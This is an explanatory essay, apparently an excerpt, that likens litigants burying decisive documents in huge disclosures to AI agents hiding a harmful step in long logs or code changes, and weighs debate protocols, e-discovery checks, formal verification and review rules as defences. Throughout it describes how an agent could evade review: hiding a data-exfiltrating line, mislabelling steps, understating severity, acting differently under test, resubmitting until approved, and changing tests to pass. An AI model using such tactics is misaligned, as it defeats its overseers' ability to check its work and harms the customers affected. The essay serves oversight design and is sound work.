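The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Brady v. Maryland requires US prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. Courts disagree about whether prosecutors can meet this duty by giving the defence access to a huge file. In United States v. Skilling (2009), Enron's former chief executive argued that prosecutors had hidden such evidence among several hundred million pages. The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the argument and held that prosecutors generally have no duty to direct a defendant to favourable evidence within a larger file.

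The court found the disclosure adequate because the file was electronic and searchable, and prosecutors had supplied indexes and a set of documents they considered important to either side. It also reasoned that prosecutors were no better placed than Skilling to find favourable evidence in the rest. But the court warned that the result might be different if prosecutors padded a file with pointless material or made it unduly hard to use. It added that they may not use a huge file to hide favourable evidence they know about, hoping that the defendant never finds it. The Supreme Court reviewed other parts of the case in 2010, but not this ruling.

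In United States v. Saffarinia (2020), prosecutors gave the defendant, a former official in a government watchdog's office, about 3.5 million pages. Judge Sullivan of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ordered them to identify any evidence favourable to the defence that they knew the pages contained. Another judge of the same court had held in 1998 that prosecutors could not meet their duty to disclose favourable evidence by giving a defendant access to 600,000 documents and expecting her to find it.

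Both decisions depend on what prosecutors know, but they place the burden on different sides. Under Skilling, a defendant who suspects that prosecutors have hidden something has to find evidence that they knew about it, while under Saffarinia, prosecutors have to identify the favourable evidence they know about without waiting for the defendant to do so. Neither decision makes them search 3.5 million pages for favourable evidence that they have not noticed.

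A duty to reveal what one knows is therefore weak without a duty to review the material first. The defendants in Blythe could not have pointed to a decisive item on their drives because they did not know what the drives contained.

England's Practice Direction 57AD deals with part of this problem. It has applied in the country's main business courts since October 2022, after a pilot that began in 2019. A party must disclose "known adverse documents", which are those it already knows damage its own case or support its opponent's, even if no one asks for them. A company counts as knowing what the people responsible for the events or the lawsuit know. It must also take reasonable steps to ask anyone who had that responsibility but has since left.

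The same practice direction requires parties to make reasonable efforts not to hand over irrelevant documents. Together, the two duties discourage parties from withholding a decisive document or padding the material around it. But a party doesn't have to mark an adverse document as adverse, so it could comply and still place the document among thousands of other relevant ones.

US securities law requires companies to tell shareholders important facts in documents such as the statements they send out before a vote. Under the "buried facts" doctrine, printing a fact somewhere in the document may not be enough. In Werner v. Werner (2001), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that a disclosure is inadequate if its presentation conceals or obscures the information. This can happen when a company buries a fact in a very long document, or scatters related facts so widely that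 a reasonable shareholder would not see how they fit together.

The doctrine therefore covers both a single buried item and evidence that is spread out. It is stronger than Rule 34 because disclosing every fact is not enough if a reasonable reader would not understand the information. It is also easier to apply to a document written for a particular reader, such as a company's statement to shareholders or an AI agent's report on its own work. A party that hands over ten years of old emails did not write them for its opponent and can't rewrite them to make them clearer.

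### How often is dumping caught?

Nobody seems to have measured how often parties bury documents or how often judges punish them for it. The 1977 report called the practice "not rare", but the passage quoted by the rules committee gave no rate. The cases above can't provide one either. Six of the seven parties in the table lost something, but these are well-known cases. They also leave out instances where the opponent didn't notice the dump, decided that complaining wasn't worth the cost, or settled privately, and instances where the judge didn't write a decision.

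A survey that the rules committee cited in 1970 shows that most requests for documents never reached a judge. At the time, a party that wanted to inspect documents was supposed to ask a judge for an order, but only about a quarter did, and about half of their motions were unopposed. Judges therefore had to settle a dispute for about one in eight of the parties that wanted documents. The survey is old and did not specifically concern dumping, but parties today still have to try to resolve such disputes themselves before going to a judge.

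Written decisions could greatly overstate how often parties lose for burying documents, as an invented example shows. Suppose that parties bury documents in 1,000 cases. Opponents notice in half of them, a quarter of those opponents complain to a judge, and half of the complaints lead to a written decision, which makes about 62 decisions. If judges ruled against the dumping party in six out of seven decisions, that party would lose in about 53 of the 1,000 cases, or around 5%. Someone who read only the decisions would put the figure at 86%.

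The document dumps that reach judges may also be the clumsy ones. Refrigerator reminders and eviction notices are easy to recognise as irrelevant, so a judge can see the problem from a handful of examples. A more careful party could surround the decisive item with documents on the same subject, all of them responsive, searchable, well organised and on time. Its opponent would have little to complain about under Rule 34, even though the experiments with language models suggest that close look-alikes hide an item far better than unrelated filler.

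Even a party that is caught may not lose much. Costs and lost privilege are real penalties, but an order to redo the work mostly requires what the party should have done in the first place. The party can also benefit from the delay. Judge Burkhardt ruled against Youngevity five months after the first batch of documents arrived and three months after the main period for collecting evidence had ended.

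## Can an opponent or a mechanical check replace reading everything?

A reviewer can sometimes reach a sound decision after checking a tiny part of a very long record. This is possible only if an opponent can find the decisive item, the reviewer can check claims one at a time, or wrongdoing is defined exactly enough for a program to check for it. Reviewers can easily have one AI model look for faults in another's work, but they can rarely define in advance everything an agent must not do.

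### An opponent who points to the error

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on their claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, the judge needs to look only at the point where the two sides finally disagree.

For example, suppose an agent makes eight purchases for $37 in total but reports $30 because it recorded the fourth purchase as $2 instead of $9. An opponent who has seen the receipts disputes the total. The agent must then split its total into two subtotals, and the opponent says which one is wrong.

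| Round | The agent's claim | The opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchases 1–4 cost $12 and purchases 5–8 cost $18 | Purchases 1–4 |
| 2 | Purchases 1–2 cost $8 and purchases 3–4 cost $4 | Purchases 3–4 |
| 3 | Purchase 3 cost $2 and purchase 4 cost $2 | Purchase 4 |

The judge checks three small additions and one receipt. The agent can't avoid being caught, because the two parts must add up to its previous claim. If that claim was false, at least one part is false too. With a million purchases, the debate takes 20 rounds, and doubling the number of purchases adds only one more.

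The judge can read even less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made of simple logical steps. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step, and three for its two inputs and its claimed result. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

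In a debate, the opponent has to do the reading that the judge skips, so this doesn't contradict the earlier theorem that ruling out a single missed document takes reading 95% of the pile. The judge saves effort only if the opponent has searched well.

An opponent might name the step in the agent's log that copied the customer database, and the judge would open that step. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the debaters can't fake the parts of the record they reveal, so the judge needs an untampered log. The opponent also has to recognise the step. If it is no better than a monitor with a separation of 4 in the earlier ranking model, and can name only one of a million steps, it will name the right one about a fifth of the time. If it names nothing, the judge learns no more than from any other search that finds nothing. A copy of the agent would be a poor opponent because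 it might overlook the same things.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a program that had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in later experiments, human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser told to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with a reason to bring up that evidence is a natural remedy.

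### When nobody can find the error

An opponent is much less useful if it knows that an argument contains an error but can't find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020, when people debated physics questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such a number, so the opponent can't tell which claim to dispute. If only one range contains a factor, a guess is right one time in ten. The dishonest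 debater can then divide that range into ten more, and after three rounds the opponent's chance of guessing right every time is one in a thousand.

The opponent can still object that some step must be wrong. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

This is worse than burying evidence in volume. Anyone who reads and understands the whole log will find the step that copied the database, but even someone who has read every line of the argument can't find the false claim about factors. An agent's software could have a flaw like this that neither the agent nor its reviewers can locate.

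One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) showed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation. For software, however, the debaters would have to explain in full why every piece of the code works.

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. A person judges the last claim directly. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

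In the example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing from an error that neither side can find.

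The method requires an honest prover to know the answers to its own smaller claims. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims can't create a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument. If the argument isn't stable, the prover loses on average even when it is right, because the judge can't tell sound unstable arguments from false ones.

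These guarantees hold on average over many questions, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for debates between real language models. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### Why a single harmful step is the hardest case

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules with a guarantee for every individual question. The opponent can either win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for closer examination.

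They give the example of a debater who claims that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion. If the debater says that 66 of them do, the majority claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 don't. In that case, an opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the conclusion. If the debater says that only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

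A claim that every item in a list is fine is the most sensitive kind, because one bad item makes it false. If a log has a million steps and only one is harmful, checking one step at random has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the lie that "No step in this log is harmful." Breaking the log into layers doesn't improve those odds. If the debaters divide it into 100 parts, each of those into 100 more, and each of those into 100 single steps, the chance of randomly following the path to the harmful step is still one in a million.

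Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts on individual questions. Debate with this kind of guarantee is therefore good at testing whether most of a log is routine, but random sampling already does that well. To find one buried step, the judge needs an honest opponent who can search at least as well as the agent can hide. The 23-bit result assumed such an opponent.

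### A speaker who can't prove everything

Without an opponent, a reviewer has to rely on what the interested party says and check a little of it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, asked which rules lead to the fewest mistakes in that situation. In their simplest example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs, and an employer wants to hire the applicant only if both went well. The employer has time to interview just one of the two bosses. The applicant wants the job either way and will say whatever helps.

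Suppose that the four possible histories (good at both jobs, only the first, only the second, or neither) are equally common.

| The employer's rule | Wrong decisions | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | Rejects those good at both | 25% |
| Always interview the first boss | Hires those good only at the first job | 25% |
| Interview whichever boss the applicant suggests | Hires everyone good at only one job | 50% |
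| Hear the applicant's claims, then toss a coin to pick the boss | Hires half of those good at only one job | 25% |

No rule can get the error rate below 25% here. Praise from one boss doesn't show whether the other job went well too, so any rule that always hires people who were good at both jobs must sometimes hire people who were good at only one. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the chances of a mistake for the three kinds of applicant with at least one good job always add up to at least 1. They call this the L-principle.

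Letting the applicant choose the evidence is the worst rule in the table, but it works well when the employer cares about the average. Suppose each job's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says and checks one job will be wrong a quarter of the time. An employer who instead checks a job that the applicant says scored at least two-thirds will be wrong only a sixth of the time. Similarly, an agent that picks its own examples can show that it often does good work, but not that it never did anything harmful.

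With two things to check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, however common each history is. This guarantee doesn't hold for a long log, because a single random check will almost always miss the one harmful step.

The employer in this model can't punish a lie. If a reviewer can, as courts do with sanctions, a small chance of discovery may be enough to deter lying. If a reviewer checks a claim 1% of the time and the penalty for lying is more than 99 times the gain, an agent that weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty would not lie. But whatever the penalty, the agent has to make specific claims that the reviewer can verify, such as "I sent files to these four addresses" rather than "I acted responsibly".

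### Checking the borderline documents

Lawsuits have a similar problem, because the party that selects the responsive documents has a reason to leave some out. Its opponent could check by reading everything, but that would expose private files unrelated to the case. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) describes a procedure that catches omissions while revealing as little as possible.

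The defendant gives every document to a trusted third party, such as an email provider or the court, and says which ones are responsive. The third party calculates which of the remaining documents are borderline, meaning they could be responsive even if every other label were correct. It doesn't judge any documents itself. It sends the borderline documents to the plaintiff, along with those the defendant marked as responsive. The plaintiff labels them all, and a court settles any disagreement.

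As a simple case, suppose software gives each document a single score from 0 to 100, and every responsive document scores higher than every unresponsive one. The defendant says that the responsive documents all score 70 or more. The third party sends the plaintiff those documents and the next one down, which scores 69. If that one isn't responsive, nothing below it can be, so one extra document is enough to check the defendant's claim, however many others there are.

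If the document at 69 turns out to be responsive, the third party hands over every document that could still be responsive, which in this example is the whole collection. The defendant therefore does best by telling the truth. Dong and colleagues prove that the plaintiff receives every responsive document and that no procedure with this guarantee can reveal fewer irrelevant ones.

The proof assumes that the software separates the two kinds of document perfectly. A damaging memo that calls an accident an "unfortunate situation" might score only 12. If the defendant marks it as irrelevant, the plaintiff sees the harmless document at 69 and never learns about the memo. So the guarantee can fail for the kind of decisive item that is hardest to find by other means.

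*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) relaxes that assumption. The third party runs continuous active learning software, which picks documents in batches, and the defendant labels each batch. The plaintiff checks every document that the defendant or the software's best cut-off marks as responsive, plus a random sample of the rest, weighted toward documents near the cut-off. If the sample includes a responsive document that the defendant rejected, the plaintiff gets to see the whole batch.

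Under the strictest form of this procedure, a defendant can hide no more responsive documents in a batch than the number of mistakes the best cut-off makes. If a batch contains 200 responsive documents and the best cut-off makes ten mistakes, recall will be at least 95%, at the confidence level the parties chose in advance. The defendant could still hide ten documents, and one of them could be decisive.

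Adding irrelevant documents to a batch barely increases the work. If the cut-off makes no mistakes and the parties want 99% confidence, an honest defendant can expect to reveal at most about 64 irrelevant documents out of 1,000, and about 127 out of a million.

Dong and colleagues tested two versions on the Enron requests about prepaid deals and an accounting rule, and compared them with showing the plaintiff every document the defendant had reviewed. The version that revealed less cut the number of irrelevant documents the plaintiff saw by up to 75%, and its recall was at most 10% lower. But the simulated defendant always told the truth, so the tests measured the burden of checking on an honest party, not how often checking catches a dishonest one. The guarantee also covers only one batch at a time, and it doesn't cover documents that the software never picks for a batch.

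Something similar might work for an agent's log. An independent party would keep the full log, the agent would mark its own sensitive steps, and a reviewer would check those steps and the unmarked ones that scored closest to the threshold for being sensitive. This would still require a score that places a disguised harmful step near the threshold, which is the same difficulty that monitors face.

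### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians can trust a proof too long for anyone to read if a program checks every line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and would take a person about 47,000 hours to read at ten seconds a line. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

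Length doesn't weaken a check of this kind, because a program examines the entire proof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It checks every step, not just a sample or the suspicious ones, so distractors have no effect on the result. Adding a million valid but useless lines would only make the check take longer. In the earlier formula for alerts, the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero, so lower richness does no damage. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a version of the same proof that appeared on 25 November was only 76,000 lines long and also passed. The shorter version is easier to study, but it doesn't make the theorem more certain.

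People still have to check that a proof the program accepts proves the right thing. They can concentrate on the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. An error in any of these could make the whole proof worthless. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. If someone had defined that function incorrectly, the theorem might be true but irrelevant to the real question. An extra axiom could assume the result that was supposed to be proved.

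Such an axiom would be a decisive item buried in 17 million lines, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Definitions are also easier to trust if people wrote them before anyone had a proof to defend. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers of any claimed proof of the hypothesis can compare its theorem with that statement. A fault in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, so it helps to run several independent checkers.

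According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI also fully formulated in Lean its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

### What a program can check in an agent's log

A program can check an agent's log in the same way if somebody can state exactly what the agent must not do. For example, if files may be sent outside the company's network only to three approved addresses, a program can check every transfer in the log against that rule, and padding won't help the agent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may do what. According to Lean, AWS modelled Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and compared the model's behaviour with that of the real software.

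But a rule about addresses covers only one kind of harm. An agent might send the database to an approved address that an outsider controls, or damage files without sending anything. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, and whether an action is harmful often depends on what the agent's employer would have wanted.

Li and colleagues imagine an agent carrying out a social science project. The agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one, but the person assigning the work may never think to say so. Even where a check exists, it may test the wrong thing. They note that AI systems often pass faulty programming exercises by changing the tests instead of solving the problem. An employer who asks for useful and honest research can't define success as exactly as a mathematician trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis can.

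Exact rules can still shorten the record that people and monitors have to judge. Suppose a program can establish that 990,000 of the million steps only read files the agent was allowed to read and changed or sent nothing, leaving 10,000. In the earlier ranking model, a team with 500 checks and a monitor with a separation of 4 would then catch a decisive step 99% of the time instead of 76%. The remaining steps would probably resemble the decisive one more closely than the average step in the full record does, which would make the gain smaller. The gain would disappear if the rule wrongly cleared the decisive step.

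## Which procedural rules could be imposed on AI agents?

A company can set rules for its agents' work, much as a court does for disclosure, and it can be stricter than any judge. The most reliable rules are to refuse work that nobody can check and to require separate approval for dangerous actions. This is because neither depends on a reviewer finding one item in a long record, whereas the other rules mostly shorten that search.

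| What courts require | Similar rule for an agent |
|---|---|
| Organise and label documents | Record every step in a fixed format |
| Disclose known adverse documents | List consequential actions, and check the list against independent records |
| Agree on narrower search terms | Limit the size of each submission |
| Hand the material over again in a usable form | Return work that reviewers can't check |
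| Present important facts so that readers notice them | Approve high-stakes actions separately |

Suppose an agent rewrites a company's billing software. The change covers 40,000 lines in 400 files, and one line sends a copy of each customer's details to an outside address. At ten seconds a line, a person would need 111 hours to read it all. A reviewer who has four hours and reads lines at random has a 3.6% chance of reading the harmful one.

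Without rules, there may be no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Projects once accepted more than half of agent-written pull requests without visible review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for pull requests written by people.

### What flooded projects did

Open-source projects let anyone propose changes or report faults, and some now receive more AI-written material than their volunteers can handle. One is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, which began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. More than 15% of the reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by lead developer Daniel Stenberg. The project stopped paying for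 reports at the end of January 2026.

By April the worthless reports had largely disappeared. But Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that the total had doubled, and that the share describing real vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%. Reports of real vulnerabilities were therefore arriving at roughly six times the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have helped, though better AI tools could explain much of the change. Accurate reports also take time to check, and by October the maintainers were overloaded.

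Pull requests became a problem later. In January Stenberg thought they caused little trouble, because about 200 automated checks screened each one before a person looked at it. By October their number was rising steeply, and many came with long AI-written explanations. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes they were submitting. According to the regular email update *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 24 October 2026), curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at once, whether or not they use AI.

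*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 project policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. The policies contain 188 measures against low-quality AI work, of which 48% close pull requests, 21% block users and 14% refuse work from autonomous agents.

### A fixed format

A party in a US lawsuit can choose how to organise its documents, but a company need not give its agents that choice. The system that runs an agent's commands could record every step in the same fields, such as the time, the command, and what the agent read, changed or sent. For a code change, the format could require the agent to separate new logic from mechanical edits, such as renaming. A shared format would also make suspicion scores easier to compare across a log.

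Suppose 36,000 of the 40,000 lines only rename things. A program can repeat the renaming and confirm that it produces exactly those lines. It would find a harmful line hidden among them, because the renaming wouldn't produce that line. The reviewer then has 4,000 lines left to read, and in four hours has a 36% chance of reading the harmful one.

Somebody has to build the format, and fixed fields can leave out useful context. An agent could also mislabel the harmful line as something innocent, such as error reporting, so as many fields as possible should be filled in by software rather than by the agent.

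Software should also choose the order in which reviewers see the files. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so whoever names them influences what reviewers read first. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the 106 participants were 64% more likely to find bugs in the first file than in the last.

A good format makes a large batch of reports manageable, even though the number of reports stays the same. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Each had its own report and a way to reproduce the fault, and many had a suggested fix, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Stenberg could import them into the project's public tracker partly by script, but people still had to judge each one. By Stenberg's update of 14 November, the project considered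 five to be confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

### A list of consequential actions

English courts make parties disclose documents they know to be adverse to their own case. A rule could similarly require an agent to list every action of certain kinds, such as sending data outside the company, deleting records, changing permissions or spending money. But an agent might not recognise an action as harmful or might leave it out, so a reviewer should compare the list with records the agent can't edit, such as network logs and bank statements.

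In the billing example, suppose the agent lists four outside addresses that the new software contacts, but a test run in an isolated environment records attempts to contact five. The reviewer then has one discrepancy to investigate, however long the change is. If the agent instead lists all five, the reviewer sees the suspicious address in a list that takes a minute to read.

Without the independent record, the list might make matters worse by reassuring people. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that acceptance seemed to depend more on how a contributor presented a change, while review effort depended more on the change's size and spread. A well-written list could therefore win approval for code that nobody had examined.

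The rule adds little work to each task once the independent logs exist. It fails if the harmful line doesn't run during the test, or if nobody thought to include that kind of harm, such as a rounding error that overcharges customers. An agent could also pad the list itself with hundreds of trivial actions. Exact definitions of what belongs on the list would help prevent that.

### A limit on size

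Courts set no fixed limit on how much a party may hand over, but programmers have long limited the size of code changes. Linux has told contributors to keep each patch to 100 lines, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022). The same paper cites a study of two older projects, Eclipse and Mozilla, in which excessive size accounted for only 0.3% of rejections.

A limit of 400 lines would divide the billing change into 100 submissions, each of which takes about 67 minutes to read. The total reading time is still 111 hours, but unread work now waits in a queue. The reviewer can approve three or four submissions in four hours, and the harmful line can't take effect until someone has read the submission that contains it.

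Reviewers also seem to check smaller changes better, though the evidence is mixed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change affected more directories, and the number of directories predicted misses better than any of the eight other factors in the model.

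Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file reduced the odds that reviewers commented on any given file by 8.7%. At that rate, going from ten files to 20 cuts the odds by about 60%. Of the files from pull requests with two or three files, or with 20 or more, over 59% needed a bug fix the next time somebody changed them, compared with 35% for pull requests with ten files. This measure is crude, because the later bug may have had nothing to do with the earlier change. But it makes sense that small pull requests could also let bugs through, since a reviewer who sees only a fragment may not understand what it does.

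AI reviewers may have similar trouble with long changes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models that are no longer the newest. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score fell from 0.66 on changes of under ten lines to 0.04 on changes of over 150 lines. But only 14 changes were that long, and all of them contained real bugs, while the short ones mostly contained artificial bugs that were easier to find. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall was due to length.

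Current models can miss faults even in a short change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches, each meant to fix one reported problem in the web framework Django. By the study's labels, 55 patches were wrong, although they had passed the usual tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share at any setting. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because in 32 of the 55 cases the problem report may not have required what the patch got wrong. Nobody wrote the patches to deceive a reviewer. If the harmful billing line were as hard to recognise as these faults, a reviewer like Opus at high effort would catch it 55% of the time after reading everything.

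An agent could get around a size limit by spreading the harm over several submissions that each look innocent. Someone therefore has to check the submissions together. The agent could also send hundreds of small submissions at once, so a company needs to limit how many can be open as well. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, introduced such a limit for pull requests (proposed code changes) in June 2026. An AI agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the user who runs it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. But the limit applies to each project separately, so a user can still send pull requests to hundreds of projects.

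### Returning what nobody can check

A company can treat an agent's work as judges treat a document dump, and reject it until it is reviewable. A reviewer who has read only 4% of a change when time runs out may feel obliged to approve it, but this rule makes the unread 96% a reason to send it back.

The maintainers of the OCaml programming language received a 13,000-line pull request for a debugging feature. The contributor wrote in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, "I did not write a single line of code." The maintainers rejected the pull request, partly because they lacked the people to review it, according to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*. Copyright was another concern.

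Other projects have drafted rules based on this idea. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for a widely used set of compiler tools, uses the term "extractive" for a contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth. Under a draft *Proposal* by the compiler team for the Rust programming language, reviewers could ask for a rewrite, cut a wordy description or close the pull request without having to defend the decision at length.

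In the billing example, the reviewer sees within minutes that the change mixes renaming with new logic, and returns it. The harmful line does no damage, but the company has to wait for its new software. Reworking the change may take an AI little effort. For instance, a far shorter version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed within days.

An agent could get around the rule by resubmitting an unreadable change until a reviewer approves it. If a hurried reviewer approves such a change 5% of the time, an agent that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it approved. Reviewers should therefore see earlier rejections, and a company should limit the number of attempts.

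Some material is too important to refuse, however badly presented. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl can't ignore AI-written vulnerability reports, because they are typically accurate despite being much too wordy, and ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. A company likewise can't refuse a log of things its agent has already done. The closest it can come to refusing is to suspend the agent until somebody has checked the log.

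### Separate approval for high-stakes actions

A rule for agents could go further than the buried facts doctrine by keeping requests for the most dangerous actions out of the long record. The agent would have to request each action separately, and a person would decide on that request alone.

In the billing example, the company's network lets the software contact only approved addresses. Adding an address requires a one-line request to someone who isn't reviewing the code. If the agent makes no request, the harmful line fails when it runs, even if nobody has read it. If the agent does make one, the approver sees a single unfamiliar address without the forty thousand lines of padding.

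Some projects already require permission for large or risky contributions. Godot (2026), which makes software for building video games, is requiring new contributors to get explicit permission before adding features or substantially reorganising code. Five Rust teams adopted a policy in August 2026 that requires contributors to arrange AI-written code with a reviewer in advance, test it fully and understand it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*. The policy also doesn't allow an AI review to replace a human one.

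The time people spend on approvals depends on how many actions need them. If an agent took a million steps, 1% needed approval, and each request took a minute, reviewing them would take about 167 hours. People would probably also start approving requests out of habit. If only 0.01% needed approval, reviewing them would take under two hours.

Curl also divides vulnerability reports by severity. Since late October 2026, researchers have reported minor vulnerabilities in public and only those rated high or critical in private. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that in recent years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of reports below high. He sees little risk that researchers will report a serious flaw in public by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem. An agent with something to hide, however, has an incentive to understate the severity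 of its actions. The company should therefore decide which kinds of action need approval, and the agent should have no say in rating the severity of its own actions.

An agent could still misuse an approved address or ask for a broad permission that covers more than the approver realises. Narrow permissions that expire would limit both problems.

### Where the comparison with litigation fails

Lawyers who bury documents risk sanctions and damage to their reputations, but these risks may not deter an agent. A ban is also less effective against an agent, because its operator can start another copy under a new account. Fines and lawsuits can still deter the company behind the agent, so penalties may need to fall on that company.

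Rules that rely on honesty are therefore especially weak for agents. About half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require contributors to disclose AI use, which is hard to enforce even with human contributors. Rust's *LLM Usage Policy* acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable and does not aim to catch every violation.

A lawsuit also has an opponent who wants to find the damaging document. A company that reviews its own agent usually wants the work finished and may be glad to find nothing. No one will complain to a judge on behalf of the customers whose details are leaking. The company can create an opponent by rewarding a second team or model for finding problems, as in the debate proposals, but it has to choose to do so.

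In other ways, agents are easier to control than litigants. Litigants collect and hand over their own records, but an agent works on systems that can log its actions without its help. A company can also plant known harmful items in an agent's work to test whether reviewers find them.

A company can also have the agent repeat the billing task in an isolated copy of the system, whereas a court can't rerun a business's past decisions. If the agent adds the harmful line in one run out of ten, 30 runs have a 96% chance of producing it at least once. A program could then compare the addresses that each version of the software tries to contact and flag any that appear in only a few versions. This wouldn't work if the agent added the line every time, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. Giving the same task to another company's model would help with the first problem.

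### Would the rules slow useful work?

The main objection to such rules is that they would slow agents down, and companies use agents because they are fast. If a person has to read 100 submissions, a change that took the agent a day to write could take nearly three weeks to approve. A competitor without such rules would finish first. Some good changes are also hard to make small. Another participant in the discussion of the OCaml pull request wrote that the feature would need a large change and take time to merge.

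Hora and colleagues warn that blocking users or restricting newcomers may also deter legitimate contributors. They suggest that researchers study whether such measures work without discouraging them.

But much of the delay comes from the checking itself, which has not sped up as much as the writing. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, while a person still takes about as long to review one. A company without a size limit avoids that delay only by approving the code without doing the 111 hours of reading, and it may spend the time later on an investigation.

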